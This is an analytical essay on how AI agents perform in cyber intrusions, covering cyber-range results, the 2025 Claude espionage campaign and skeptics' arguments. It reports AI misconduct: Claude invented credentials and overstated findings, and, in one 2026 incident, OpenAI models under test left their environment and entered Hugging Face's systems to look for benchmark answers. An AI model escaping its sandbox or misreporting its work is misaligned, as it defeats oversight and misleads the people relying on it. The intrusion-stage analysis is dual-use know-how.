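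Decoys could, however, waste the time of people on the defender's side. An honest researcher's agent has no private certificate and would lose as much time as an attacker's agent. Some agents would report a decoy without a proof, which Kaikai Zhang and colleagues count as a setback for the attacker because it makes the agent's output less accurate. If the agent belongs to a well-meaning volunteer, the false report goes to the maintainers. The maintainers can dismiss it quickly if they know where their decoys are, but they can't publish a list of them without also informing attackers.

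## Intrusions into live networks

The agents in Heelan's QuickJS experiment and in ExploitGym attacked copies of their targets, so they could fail as often as their budgets allowed. An intruder who wants a company's files eventually has to work on the company's own machines. For such tasks, Heelan adds a third condition to the two described earlier: an agent should be able to find its solution offline before using it on the real target. If the agent has to search on the real target, the defenders may notice a single wrong action and throw the agent out, and the attacker may then lose the whole operation.

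Heelan names four tasks that do not meet this condition: breaking in with an exploit, moving from one machine to others, keeping access, and using that access to steal data. Heelan considers the QuickJS results weaker evidence about these tasks because an attacker can't complete them just by paying for a wider search. But Heelan thinks it would be odd if models that can write software and run a company's systems could not do them.

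When Heelan was writing in January 2026, there was little public information about how models performed in real intrusions. Heelan suggested watching site reliability engineering, the legal job of keeping a company's live systems running, because it poses the same difficulty. An engineer who deletes the main database, like an intruder who makes a serious mistake, can't simply try again. If companies began selling agents that did this job with general-purpose models, the same models could probably do much of an intruder's work. At the time, Heelan knew of no company that had automated the job completely.

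### Which stages an attacker can rehearse

Automatic checking helps more at stages of an intrusion where the attacker can practice on a copy, see at once whether an attempt worked, and recover from a failure.

| Stage | Copy to practice on | Success visible at once | Recovery from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in public software | Yes | Yes, if it causes a crash | Yes |
| Writing an exploit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
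| Scanning the target from outside | No | Mostly | Usually |
| Using the exploit on the target | Of the software, but not of its settings | Usually | Sometimes |
| Trying stolen passwords | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Moving to other machines | Of common components only | Usually | Sometimes |
| Staying hidden | Of security products, but not of the staff | No | Rarely |
| Stealing data | No | The copying is, but the data's value may not be | Rarely |

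The first two rows cover nearly everything in the earlier sections. In the later rows, the attacker depends on details that outsiders can't copy, such as a company's settings, accounts and working habits. An exploit that worked every time on the attacker's machine may crash the real service because an administrator configured it differently.

Staying hidden is the hardest stage to check, because when nothing happens after an intruder's latest action, the defenders may have missed it or may be watching. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this difficulty. The model was much more capable overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%. This is one evaluator's comparison of two models, and the lack of progress may have another cause.

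### What a chance of detection does to retries

In the earlier example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time needs about 40 tries in all if it can check and retry each step. That figure assumes that failed tries cost nothing. Suppose instead that each failed try has a chance d of getting the intruder thrown out. If p is the chance that one try at a step succeeds, then

chance of finishing n steps = (p / (p + (1 − p)d))^n

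For 20 steps, this gives the following results:

| Chance that a failed try ends the intrusion (d) | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 38% | 90% |
| 20% | 3% | 64% |
| 100% | 0.0001% | 12% |

With these invented numbers, even a small chance of detection greatly reduces an unreliable model's chance of success. A model that is right 90% of the time is affected much less because it makes fewer mistakes for anyone to notice. Heelan's third condition therefore protects defenders less as models improve, even if the defenders are as watchful as before.

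The formula leaves out the chance that defenders notice a successful step. Including it would lower all of these figures. The formula also covers only one victim. A spy who needs documents from one ministry may have a single chance, but a criminal willing to rob any company can move on to another. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.6% chance (the table's 3% before rounding) at each of 30 companies would have a 55% chance of getting into at least one.

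### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools and aimed it at about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. It got Claude to take part by posing as security firm employees who were testing defenses.

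Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted through stolen data. It confirmed that an exploit worked by checking for a signal from the target, much like the connection in Heelan's shell tests. People chose the targets and approved three kinds of decision: going from scanning to attacking, using stolen credentials to reach further systems, and choosing which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

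All three approvals came just before actions that an attacker can't easily take back. The operators evidently did not trust the model to make those decisions alone. They had reason not to, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and reported public information as important discoveries. Anthropic concluded that the need to verify every claim remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

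Trying a credential shows whether it works, so nobody has to rely on the model's claim. The false-acceptance rate is close to zero for the claim that a password currently opens a given account, but the check rejects some correct passwords, for instance when the account also requires a code from a phone.

Testing a credential by logging in happens on the victim's machine, unlike a sanitizer check, which the attacker can run on their own. Each attempt can leave a record, and repeated failures may lock the account or alert security staff. If only one in ten of a model's claimed credentials works, the attacker makes an average of nine failed logins for each successful one. Even a successful login can expose the intruder, because some defenders plant fake accounts that raise an alarm when used.

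An attacker can't test whether a discovery is important by logging in. A person or another model has to recognize when a supposedly secret document is already public. Mistaking a public document for a secret one is less dangerous for the attacker than a failed login, because reading a stolen file on one's own computer alerts nobody.

The campaign shows that a model prone to inventing results could still do most of the work in real intrusions when people approved the risky steps. It doesn't show how well the model would have done without them. Anthropic has records of what Claude did but does not name the victims or explain why most of the 30 attempts failed. Anthropic also uncovered the operation, after the sustained activity triggered detection. An attacker who rents a model from a company has to avoid detection by both the company and the victim. Running an open-weight model removes the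 need to evade the company.

### Network exercises with nobody watching

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' intrusion skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

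In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI thought a higher limit would probably have raised the scores.

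If Mythos Preview had been allowed only one try at each of the 32 steps, it would have needed a 98.4% success rate per step to complete all of them in 6 of 10 attempts. Its real success rate per try may have been much lower, because it could retry. The networks were small, and the models started with access to them. In July 2026, AISI acknowledged that its ranges still had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so d in the formula above was zero.

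AISI then built harder ranges, and on December 1 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the US security company SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research divisions. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity.

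Zero Energy has no planted attack route, unlike The Last Ones, which was built with a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to follow. The models started on a machine connected to the network, but they had no network account. To succeed, they had to recover the stored hash of the research division's administrator password. The hash works like a flag, so AISI could recognize a successful attack without knowing the method in advance.

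AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. If its true success rate were below 78%, a perfect score in 12 runs would happen less than 5% of the time. The five hours in Constantin's headline presumably refer to the fastest run, because Zorz gives these medians:

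| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. The result is strong evidence that models can plan and carry out a long network attack without following a prepared route.

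It is much weaker evidence about Heelan's third condition. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system to investigate alerts and respond. GPT-6.2 Astra could experiment for 15 hours without anyone cutting it off. A real company might have noticed in the first hour, or not at all.

AISI lists other ways the exercise was easier than it should have been. The designers intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a badly configured router let them reach internal services without doing so. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onward. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off.

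Zero Energy differs from a real network in other ways, which could make it easier or harder to attack. It is small, has no real users and doesn't use the cloud services that most companies rely on for logins. It also lacks the forgotten old machines that often give real intruders an easy way in. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could have improved the results. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that this progress changes the risk calculation for every organization.

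### Exercises with AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first ran an attacking AI agent against several simulated networks, then repeated some of the attacks while other AI agents defended the machines. The defenders could close security holes, watch for intruders and respond.

| Exercise | No defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags captured | None captured |
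| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags captured | None captured |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines taken | None taken |
| Enterprise scenario | 11 of 13 machines taken | 45% fewer taken, and progress three times slower |

The MHBench rows show the most effective of three ways to deploy the defenders. The effects are large and suggest that scores from undefended ranges are a poor guide to attacks on a watched network. However, the conditions favored the defenders. In one arrangement, a single agent had full control of every machine and could change settings on all of them at once. No real employees depended on those machines, so the agent could block things freely. In the MHBench exercises, the attacker also had only an hour.

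The defending agents began by tightening the machines' security, which took between 3 and 15 minutes, so an attacker may have failed because the holes were gone rather than because it was caught. The experiments don't separate the effect of these repairs from the consequences of a wrong move, which are the subject of Heelan's third condition.

Alias2-mini, a smaller model built to run on a company's own computers, detected the attacker in the enterprise scenario ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But it never changed the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of a system it was supposed to protect. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. An intruder's mistake ends an intrusion only if someone notices it and responds competently. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mostly work for Alias Robotics, the company the model is named after, so they had no obvious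 reason to exaggerate this failure.

The lockout also shows that defenders have to work on live networks. A defending agent that shuts down the wrong service can hurt its own company as much as an intruder would. This may be one reason Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggled to keep pace.

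Agents have also worked on real networks with permission. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test in which a system called ARTEMIS looked for weaknesses in a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. The network was far larger and messier than a typical cyber range. But in an authorized test, an agent may be able to continue after being noticed.

### Real intrusions and attacks in 2026

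*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that, in the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI models under test left their environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for benchmark answers. Live operations are therefore within reach of language models, but a single incident can't establish how often such an attempt would succeed or how well it would work against a more closely watched target.

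Criminals have used AI for the parts of an attack that they can test in advance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first time Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool, and several criminal groups planned to use it against many targets at once. Google helped the tool's developers deal with the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

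This was a logic flaw in which the developers had coded an exception based on something they should not have trusted, so a sanitizer would not have detected it. The attackers could still check the exploit easily without a general checker, because they had a specific claim to test. They could install the tool themselves and see whether they could get in without the second step.

Google's evidence that a model was involved is the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. The invented score did not affect whether the exploit worked. The criminals also needed a valid username and password to use the exploit on a real target, and they could not get these by practicing on a copy.

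Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a North Korean state-backed group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. Other attackers tried out AI agents in deliberately vulnerable test environments, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them. A suspected Chinese actor used AI agents against real organizations, scanning a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform and checking them for vulnerabilities. Google does not report that the actor got in.

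For most of 2026, British officials saw many more software flaws but no matching increase in attacks. Martin wrote in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 3 that there was still no corresponding rise in exploitation. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, nevertheless expected one because AI could find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale.

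The number of exploited flaws is a poor guide to the number of attacks. For example, if attackers always exploited 1% of known flaws, and the number of known flaws doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, they would exploit 200 flaws instead of 100. But the number of attacks would not necessarily double, because attackers can use one flaw in thousands of break-ins and another in only one.

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organizations in several sectors had described attacks by people using agent software originally designed for authorized security tests. The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were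 faster, more persistent and operated on a larger scale, but the agency stressed that they were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked.

If a company doesn't read its logs, an agent can keep trying until something works, much as it could on an undefended range, because failed attempts have no consequences. The third condition protects organizations that notice intruders and respond, but the NCSC's finding suggests that many of the recent victims had neglected basic security.

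## What the cases show about the skeptical argument

The main cases differ in what their checks established and how much work they left to people. In the table, a "copy" is a version of the target that an agent can attack privately.

| Case | Check | What a pass certifies | What it misses | Copy needed? | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep and SQLite, 2024 | Crash of a debugging build | An input makes that build fail | Whether an ordinary build is exploitable | Yes | Chose the code changes to study and judged the danger |
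| AIxCC final, 2025 | Crash through a harness | An input makes the program fail | Whether a patch is right | Yes | Planted the flaws and reviewed the patches |
| Mythos Preview's search, 2026 | AddressSanitizer report | The program made a forbidden memory access | Severity, and most logic flaws | Yes | Rated the flaws and reported them |
| Model-written harnesses, 2025–2026 | Crash while the harness runs | The code fails when called in that way | Whether outside input could cause the failure | Yes | Sorted real bugs from harness errors |
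| QuickJS exploits, 2026 | A forbidden effect, such as a connection from a shell | The exploit works on that build | Whether it works elsewhere | Yes | Set the goals and wrote the test |
| ExploitGym, 2026 | Newly generated flag | The agent ran code with forbidden privileges | Which flaw it used | Yes | Settled disagreements between AI judges |
| XBOW and ToFu, 2025–2026 | Planted secrets and coded rules | The software broke a stated rule | Rules that nobody stated | Usually | Wrote the checks |
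| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Signal from the target, or a working login | The intruder has that access | Whether anyone noticed | No | Chose targets and approved the risky steps |
| Zero Energy, 2026 | Administrator's password hash | The agent obtained the protected secret | Whether a security team would have stopped it | No, but failures cost nothing | Built the network |

In every row, someone defined success beforehand, and a program could then apply that definition without analyzing the agent's method. This is why the checks take little effort to run. It is also the reason for most of the entries in the "misses" column, because a program can test only what someone has specified.

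The attacker lacked a private copy only in the last two cases. The spies had to check their results where the victims might notice, but the models in Zero Energy could fail almost as freely as they could have on a copy.

Human work has also shifted to later in the process. In 2024, people picked the code changes that Big Sleep studied. By 2026, Mythos Preview ranked the files itself, and people did most of their work after flaws were found, by rating, reporting and repairing them.

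### What the skeptics hold

The most precise claim comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who argues that a language model can't plan or check plans by itself but can usefully propose plans for something else to check. Kambhampati and colleagues gave models 600 puzzles about stacking blocks. Without a worked example to follow, Claude 3 Opus solved 59%, the best score of any model tested. The researchers then disguised the names of the objects and actions, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, and Claude 3 Opus solved none. They concluded that models mostly recall plans for similar problems instead of working one out.

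In one experiment, GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a color. Asking it to criticize and revise its own answers made its results worse, because it failed to recognize correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones.

Their remedy, LLM-Modulo, is a loop in which the model proposes a plan and a set of external critics each check one aspect of it. Any problems they find go back to the model, which tries again until a plan passes every check. The model can also help an expert write the rules that the critics apply. If the critics are sound, every accepted plan is correct. Completeness depends on the model, because the system cannot accept a plan the model never proposes. The later paper *Position* (2025) describes such systems as generate-and-test, and says they raise the question of who does the verifying and with what guarantees.

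Big Sleep and the exploit-writing agents fit this design closely, with a sanitizer or a grader as the critic. Their success is consistent with Kambhampati's framework, which predicts that such combinations can work. His group found the rush to build agents concerning, because "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences," and did not infer that unreliable agents are safe.

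Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and later founded AMI Labs, objects to language models on more general grounds. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. An agent with such a model can compare actions before taking one. LeCun thinks building a world model requires training on images, video and other noisy data, rather than mainly on text. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he considers language models superhuman at translation and some coding, but does not think they can lead to human-level intelligence.

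LeCun dismissed the alarm over Mythos Preview. Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* quotes his post, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". He was responding to the security company Aisle, which had claimed that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of Anthropic's analysis.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, made a more detailed case in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He pointed out that the tested software had its sandboxing turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that the model was only incrementally better than recent ones. He still considered the demonstration a proof of concept and a reason to improve regulation and technical defenses.

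Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Stroebl on the study of leaky checkers, are skeptical about how fast AI will change the world. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what a system can do in a demonstration and what people can trust it to do, which has held back agents in real work. They accept that people will misuse AI, but think the main defenses belong outside the model, such as email filters and programs for finding software flaws.

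### Why unreliability doesn't imply safety

Sean Heelan's essay on QuickJS shows why cheap checks matter, although it doesn't discuss the skeptics. An attacker needs only one working exploit, so the number of failed attempts matters little if a machine can discard them. A low success rate therefore can't be used to judge safety without knowing how much each attempt and check costs. In the QuickJS experiments, Heelan could solve harder challenges by using more tokens, and he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models' ability. OpenAI had described a similar pattern in its bug-finding project Aardvark, where using more tokens found more and better bugs.

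Heelan admits that much of this forecast is uncertain but thinks it would be better to prepare for industrialized hacking and be wrong than to be unprepared if it happens. This is an argument about what to do, and it holds even if industrialized hacking is fairly unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay helps explain why hacking differs from most of the fields they discuss. They compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. They expect slow progress in consequential applications that people "cannot easily" simulate. Exploit writing is consequential, but it is more like chess than driving, because an attacker can simulate the target by running a copy of it, and a failed attempt harms nobody.

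The reliability gap also restrains honest users more than criminals. A hospital or an airline is accountable for what its software does, but if a criminal's agent crashes a stranger's server, the criminal only loses a target and someone else has to deal with the damage. Regulation and professional norms slow adoption in medicine and law much more than they slow a ransomware gang.

LeCun's objection about world models has a similar answer when the agent has a copy of the target. An agent that can't predict what an input will do to a program can run the program and see, and a debugger shows the resulting state in more detail than any prediction would. In LeCun's terms, the test machine supplies the next state of the world, and the agent can return to the previous state by restarting the machine. This works only for systems that someone can copy and restart, so the objection is stronger on a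 live network.

Skeptics also claim that Mythos Preview was only an incremental advance. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, describes its score of 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, as solid progress and not a nightmarish leap. On Anthropic's Firefox task, however, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced 2. An advance can be incremental by one measure and large by another. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets only one try at each, raising its success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises its chance of finishing from 8% to 36%. Skeptics cite this compounding as a reason why long tasks fail, but it also means that small improvements can make those tasks succeed rather suddenly.

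Aisle's result supports LeCun and Marcus on a narrower point. If cheaper models can do much of the same work, Anthropic's model was less special than the publicity suggested. But that is hardly reassuring, because it means more people can already do it. By November 2026 an open-weight model had turned public fixes into working exploits for released versions of Firefox. This also counters part of Marcus's complaint that the April tests were artificially easy.

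### The model or the system

Marcus and Kambhampati both stress that the successful systems contain much more than a language model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus examines leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One central component has 3,167 lines of ordinary code, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nested conditions. Marcus calls this design neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit rules, and concludes that the rules, not scaling, made the product better.

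One can test this by changing either the model or its tools and keeping the other fixed. Naptime's tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-try score on Meta's exercises from 0.02 to 0.71. The model was the same, so the gain came from the tools. But the tools did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic's Firefox experiment changed only the model, and the newer model did far better. So the model and the tools both matter, and Marcus's explanation covers only one of them. But a better model isn't necessarily a larger one, so these results aren't evidence for scaling in particular.

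The supporting software has also become much simpler since the AIxCC final. A skeptic can still say that the model doesn't check its own work, but AddressSanitizer, which does the checking, is free to download, and any attacker who can run a model can run it too.

Judging danger therefore means considering the model together with whatever an attacker can easily add to it. The distinction between the model and these additions still matters, because an evaluation that gives a model no tools will understate the risk, as Meta's tests did. It also matters for efficiency. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which a hybrid planner used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival. Marcus adds that this hybrid was built for one purpose and that such designs are "not a panacea". If a general-purpose hybrid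 achieved similar savings in hacking, each confirmed exploit would be much cheaper to produce.

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude from this distinction that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell marketing from fraud. In their example, an attacker uses AI to read social media profiles, choose an employee and write the email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the harmful purpose exists only in the attacker's software that joins them. The espionage campaign of 2025 fits this account rather well, since the operators got Claude's help by posing as a security firm.

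This is a good argument against relying on refusals alone, but it doesn't show that control over the model is useless. Anthropic detected the spies because they were renting Claude from the company, and they would have had more trouble if nobody had sold them access.

### How much of the harm lies in the checkable stages

An exploit that works on an attacker's private machine harms a company only when somebody uses it, and the later stages of an intrusion have weaker checks. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, arguing that some published successes in planning occurred only because the test world was "forgiving and ergodic", roughly meaning that no mistake was permanent. Heelan's third condition, that the agent can search offline, describes the same situation for an attacker.

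An invented example shows how much the checkable stages can contribute. Suppose an intrusion requires an exploit, which the model writes correctly once in 100 tries, followed by five steps on the victim's network, each with an 80% chance of success and only one try. If the attacker also gets only one try at the exploit, the intrusion has about a 0.3% chance of success. If the attacker can test exploits privately until one works, the chance rises to 33%. Checking exploits makes the intrusion 100 times more likely to succeed, but it can't raise the chance above 33%, because the five later steps must still all succeed on the first try.

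How close a real attack comes to the favorable end of this range depends on the target. Smart contracts are the extreme case, because an attacker can rehearse the whole theft on a local copy of the blockchain, including the transfer of the money. Routers and internet-connected cameras, Heelan's example, are nearly as bad. Heelan was "almost certain" that agents built on Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits from the firmware of a huge number of such devices, with less than a week's work. Many of these devices are unattended, so nobody would be watching for a failed attempt.

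Stealing documents from a well-defended ministry is very different, because the attacker has to explore a network that nobody outside can copy and must avoid notice throughout. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at most of Irregular's tests but no better at evasion. If that result holds more widely, progress in skills that can be checked automatically has so far done little to improve evasion, the skill that such an operation most requires.

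The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in late 2026 complicates this picture. It came from agents carrying out live intrusions, which were supposed to be hard to automate, though the targets were often poorly defended organizations. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so the rise did not come from the checkable work of finding zero-days.

Two months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Marcus noted in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic was now selling a Mythos model with guardrails and, correctly, that no catastrophe had followed. But two months without one is weak evidence, because the first users were defenders and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September.

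### Does the skill carry over?

More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they object that most measurements of that possibility use tasks where success is easy to test.

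Their own project, CRUX, gives agents long, untidy tasks instead. In its first results, frontier agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is good evidence that agents that succeed at checkable tasks don't automatically succeed at others. But the result covers one kind of task at one moment, in a field where new models appear every few weeks, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly.

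박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports LeCun's statement in Seoul that current AI only replays knowledge humans have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Both fields have unusually good checkers, since a machine can check proofs line by line and run programs against tests. LeCun's exceptions therefore also fit the view that progress depends on having something to check against, though he may not have intended to make that point.

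Two things could carry over from hacking to other work, and each needs its own evidence. One is the method of generating many candidates and discarding the bad ones, which works only if the new field also has a checker. The other is the skill a model gains by practicing on checkable tasks, which might remain useful where no checker exists.

The evidence on skill is mixed. Anthropic says Mythos Preview became good at exploits without explicit training for them, so skill evidently carries over from ordinary programming to hacking, but both have automatic tests. Zero Energy is a better example, because the models had no prepared route and only the final goal had a simple check. Evasion is the discouraging example for attackers, because it is hard to check even afterwards.

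Kambhampati's suspicion that models only recall familiar solutions looks weaker than it did in 2024. Claude 3 Opus's score on the block puzzles fell from 59% to zero when the names were disguised. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on an older test and 39% on V8 flaws from the summer of 2026, which were too recent for it to have studied, and the newer test was also harder. Some of the older score may reflect memory, but a system that could only recall old exploits should have scored close to zero on the new flaws.

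Bruce Schneier expects the method to spread to rules that aren't software. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, he compares the tax code to a program in which loopholes are the vulnerabilities and avoidance strategies are the exploits. He expects models to suggest many tricks that don't work, and attorneys and accountants to sort through them. He suspects that investment banks are already trying this in secret.

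The comparison is persuasive about generating ideas, but tax schemes are much harder to check, because no tool like a sanitizer confirms that one is legal. An accountant can work out how much a scheme would save, but its legality may stay uncertain for years, until a tax authority or court considers it. In the earlier cost formula, checking would cost far more than generating. Banks might still pay because one good loophole can be worth a fortune, so an expensive check delays this kind of search but doesn't prevent it.

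Narayanan and Kapoor warn that tasks which are easy to measure are usually poor samples of professional work. A bar exam is easier to grade than a legal filing, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can practice law. Heelan criticizes capture-the-flag puzzles for the same weakness. The warning applies less to a working exploit for current software, because that is what exploit writers are paid to produce.

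### Who gains more from the same checks

A sanitizer is equally accurate whether an attacker or a defender runs it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that powerful AI tools often shift the balance toward defenders, who can examine their own systems and fix flaws before anyone attacks. They cite Google, which added language models to its fuzzing tools. They also warn that if developers made models useless for finding bugs, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers would train their own models.

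Fuzzing is the obvious precedent. It became a routine part of defense, although anyone could download AFL and it would have been reasonable to fear that it would mostly help attackers. By late 2024, OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities. Defenders have lasting advantages in this kind of search. They can test a change before releasing it, as Google now does every day with Chrome, and they can write better harnesses because they know their own code.

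But the precedent fits language models imperfectly. When a fuzzer produced a crash, an expert might spend days working out whether it was exploitable, which gave defenders some time. Language models now write the exploit as well. The pace also differs. OSS-Fuzz took about eight years to reach 11,000 fixes, or roughly 1,400 a year. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had reported over 5,000 flaws to open-source maintainers, most of them within a few months, and maintainers were known to have patched only 629.

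Automatic checks make flaws easier to find, which helps both attackers and defenders. The attacker then needs an exploit, for which there is an excellent automatic check. The defender needs a patch, and AIxCC showed that automatic tests are often inadequate for checking patches. Every user then has to install the patch. Schneier thinks finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, and he expects more danger in the short term.

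In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, which Schneier wrote with Barath Raghavan, the outlook depends on the kind of system:

- Some flaws will be easy to find, verify and patch automatically.
- In ordinary web applications hosted in the cloud, flaws may be hard to find, but the operator can verify them easily and deploy an update quickly.
- In household appliances and industrial equipment, flaws are easy to find and fairly easy to verify, but often nobody can patch them.
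- In large systems made of thousands of interacting services, an agent can find apparent flaws in the code but has trouble reproducing them, so real and false reports are hard to tell apart.

Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting equipment that nobody can patch behind restrictive firewalls, and giving each part of a large system only the access it needs. They also think defenders should use the attackers' procedure in advance, running AI agents against copies of their own systems until they have eliminated the false positives and confirmed the fixes. They expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, especially with phones, browsers and major internet services, after perhaps a few years of constant hacks.

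The optimistic argument assumes that flaws are fixed faster than new ones appear. Schneier observes that attackers can never again use the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed after searching with Mythos Preview. But companies keep releasing new code, much of it written by AI. Schneier expects AI to write more secure software over time. If it does, there should be fewer flaws left to find, but the search may never end if AI mainly increases the amount of code.

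Fast repairs matter more as attackers' models improve. As a hypothetical example, an outsider might have a 1% chance each week of independently finding a flaw that a defender has already reported. The chance that the outsider finds it before it is fixed is then 2% if maintainers take two weeks and 12% if they take 13. If better models raise the weekly chance to 5%, those figures become 10% and 49%. Anthropic says independent rediscovery is becoming more common, which means prompt repairs close more flaws that attackers would have found and a backlog leaves more of them open.

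The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends at least as much on who does the repairs as on the accuracy of the check. Google can direct its own engineers to fix Chrome, whereas FFmpeg depends mostly on volunteers, and the owner of an old camera may never learn that a fix exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected part of defense against AI risks. The cases support that view, but it also means that access to AI alone won't benefit defenders.

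### Which skeptical claims survive

For memory flaws and exploits, the original inference fails. A model can be wrong in most of its attempts and still deliver results that are almost all correct, and people have used such systems to break software that was still unsafe after decades of testing. This is true whether or not the model "really" plans. The claim that a language model cannot carry out a long attack without a prepared route also fails after Zero Energy, at least for networks with no security team.

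Kambhampati's claim that models judge their own work badly has held up much better. The open-weight models tested on ExploitBench sometimes achieved results they had labelled impossible. An external test makes this weakness nearly harmless to the attacker. Without such a test, as with many logic flaws, the models produce plausible false reports that someone else has to read.

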